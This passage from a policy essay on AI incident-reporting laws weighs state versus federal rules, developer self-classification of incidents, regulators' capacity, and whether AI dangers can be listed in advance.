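Some critics worry more about the number of different rules than about who applies them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a regulatory patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a federal framework should replace the state laws. The three states' shared definition already spares developers some of the work of complying with different rules. That work would grow if each state added its own list of events, which is a real drawback of letting every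 authority write its own categories.

### What the disagreement turns on

The disagreement over whether to restrict self-classification is partly about companies' motives. OpenAI's record in 2026 supports both sides. It told the EU about the Hugging Face breach even though its duty to do so was doubtful, but it waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If most wrong classifications come from honest confusion, clearer definitions of events and a default tier for doubtful cases should fix many of them. If they come from self-interest, the law also needs larger fines and an outsider who can read the company's logs. Audits of decisions not to report, which hardly anyone outside the companies can see at present, would help show which explanation is right.

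Opponents and supporters of wider reporting also disagree about how much authorities can handle. Opponents tend to treat an agency's capacity as fixed, so each extra report delays the others, while supporters expect capacity to grow. Expertise may be harder to expand than a budget, because the laboratories are hiring from the same small group of people. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined OES, one has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Authorities could start with a modest number of clearly defined events and add more as their staff grew, which would suit both sides better than a broad duty they don't have time to enforce.

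The last dispute is whether anyone can list AI's dangers in advance. The Institute for Law and AI is right that many can be listed, since break-ins, stolen weights and disabled controls all leave some trace. Bailey's warning applies to the rest, such as a conversation that helps someone design a pathogen but looks like ordinary research. The authorities would then depend on the developer to recognise the danger and decide that it was urgent.
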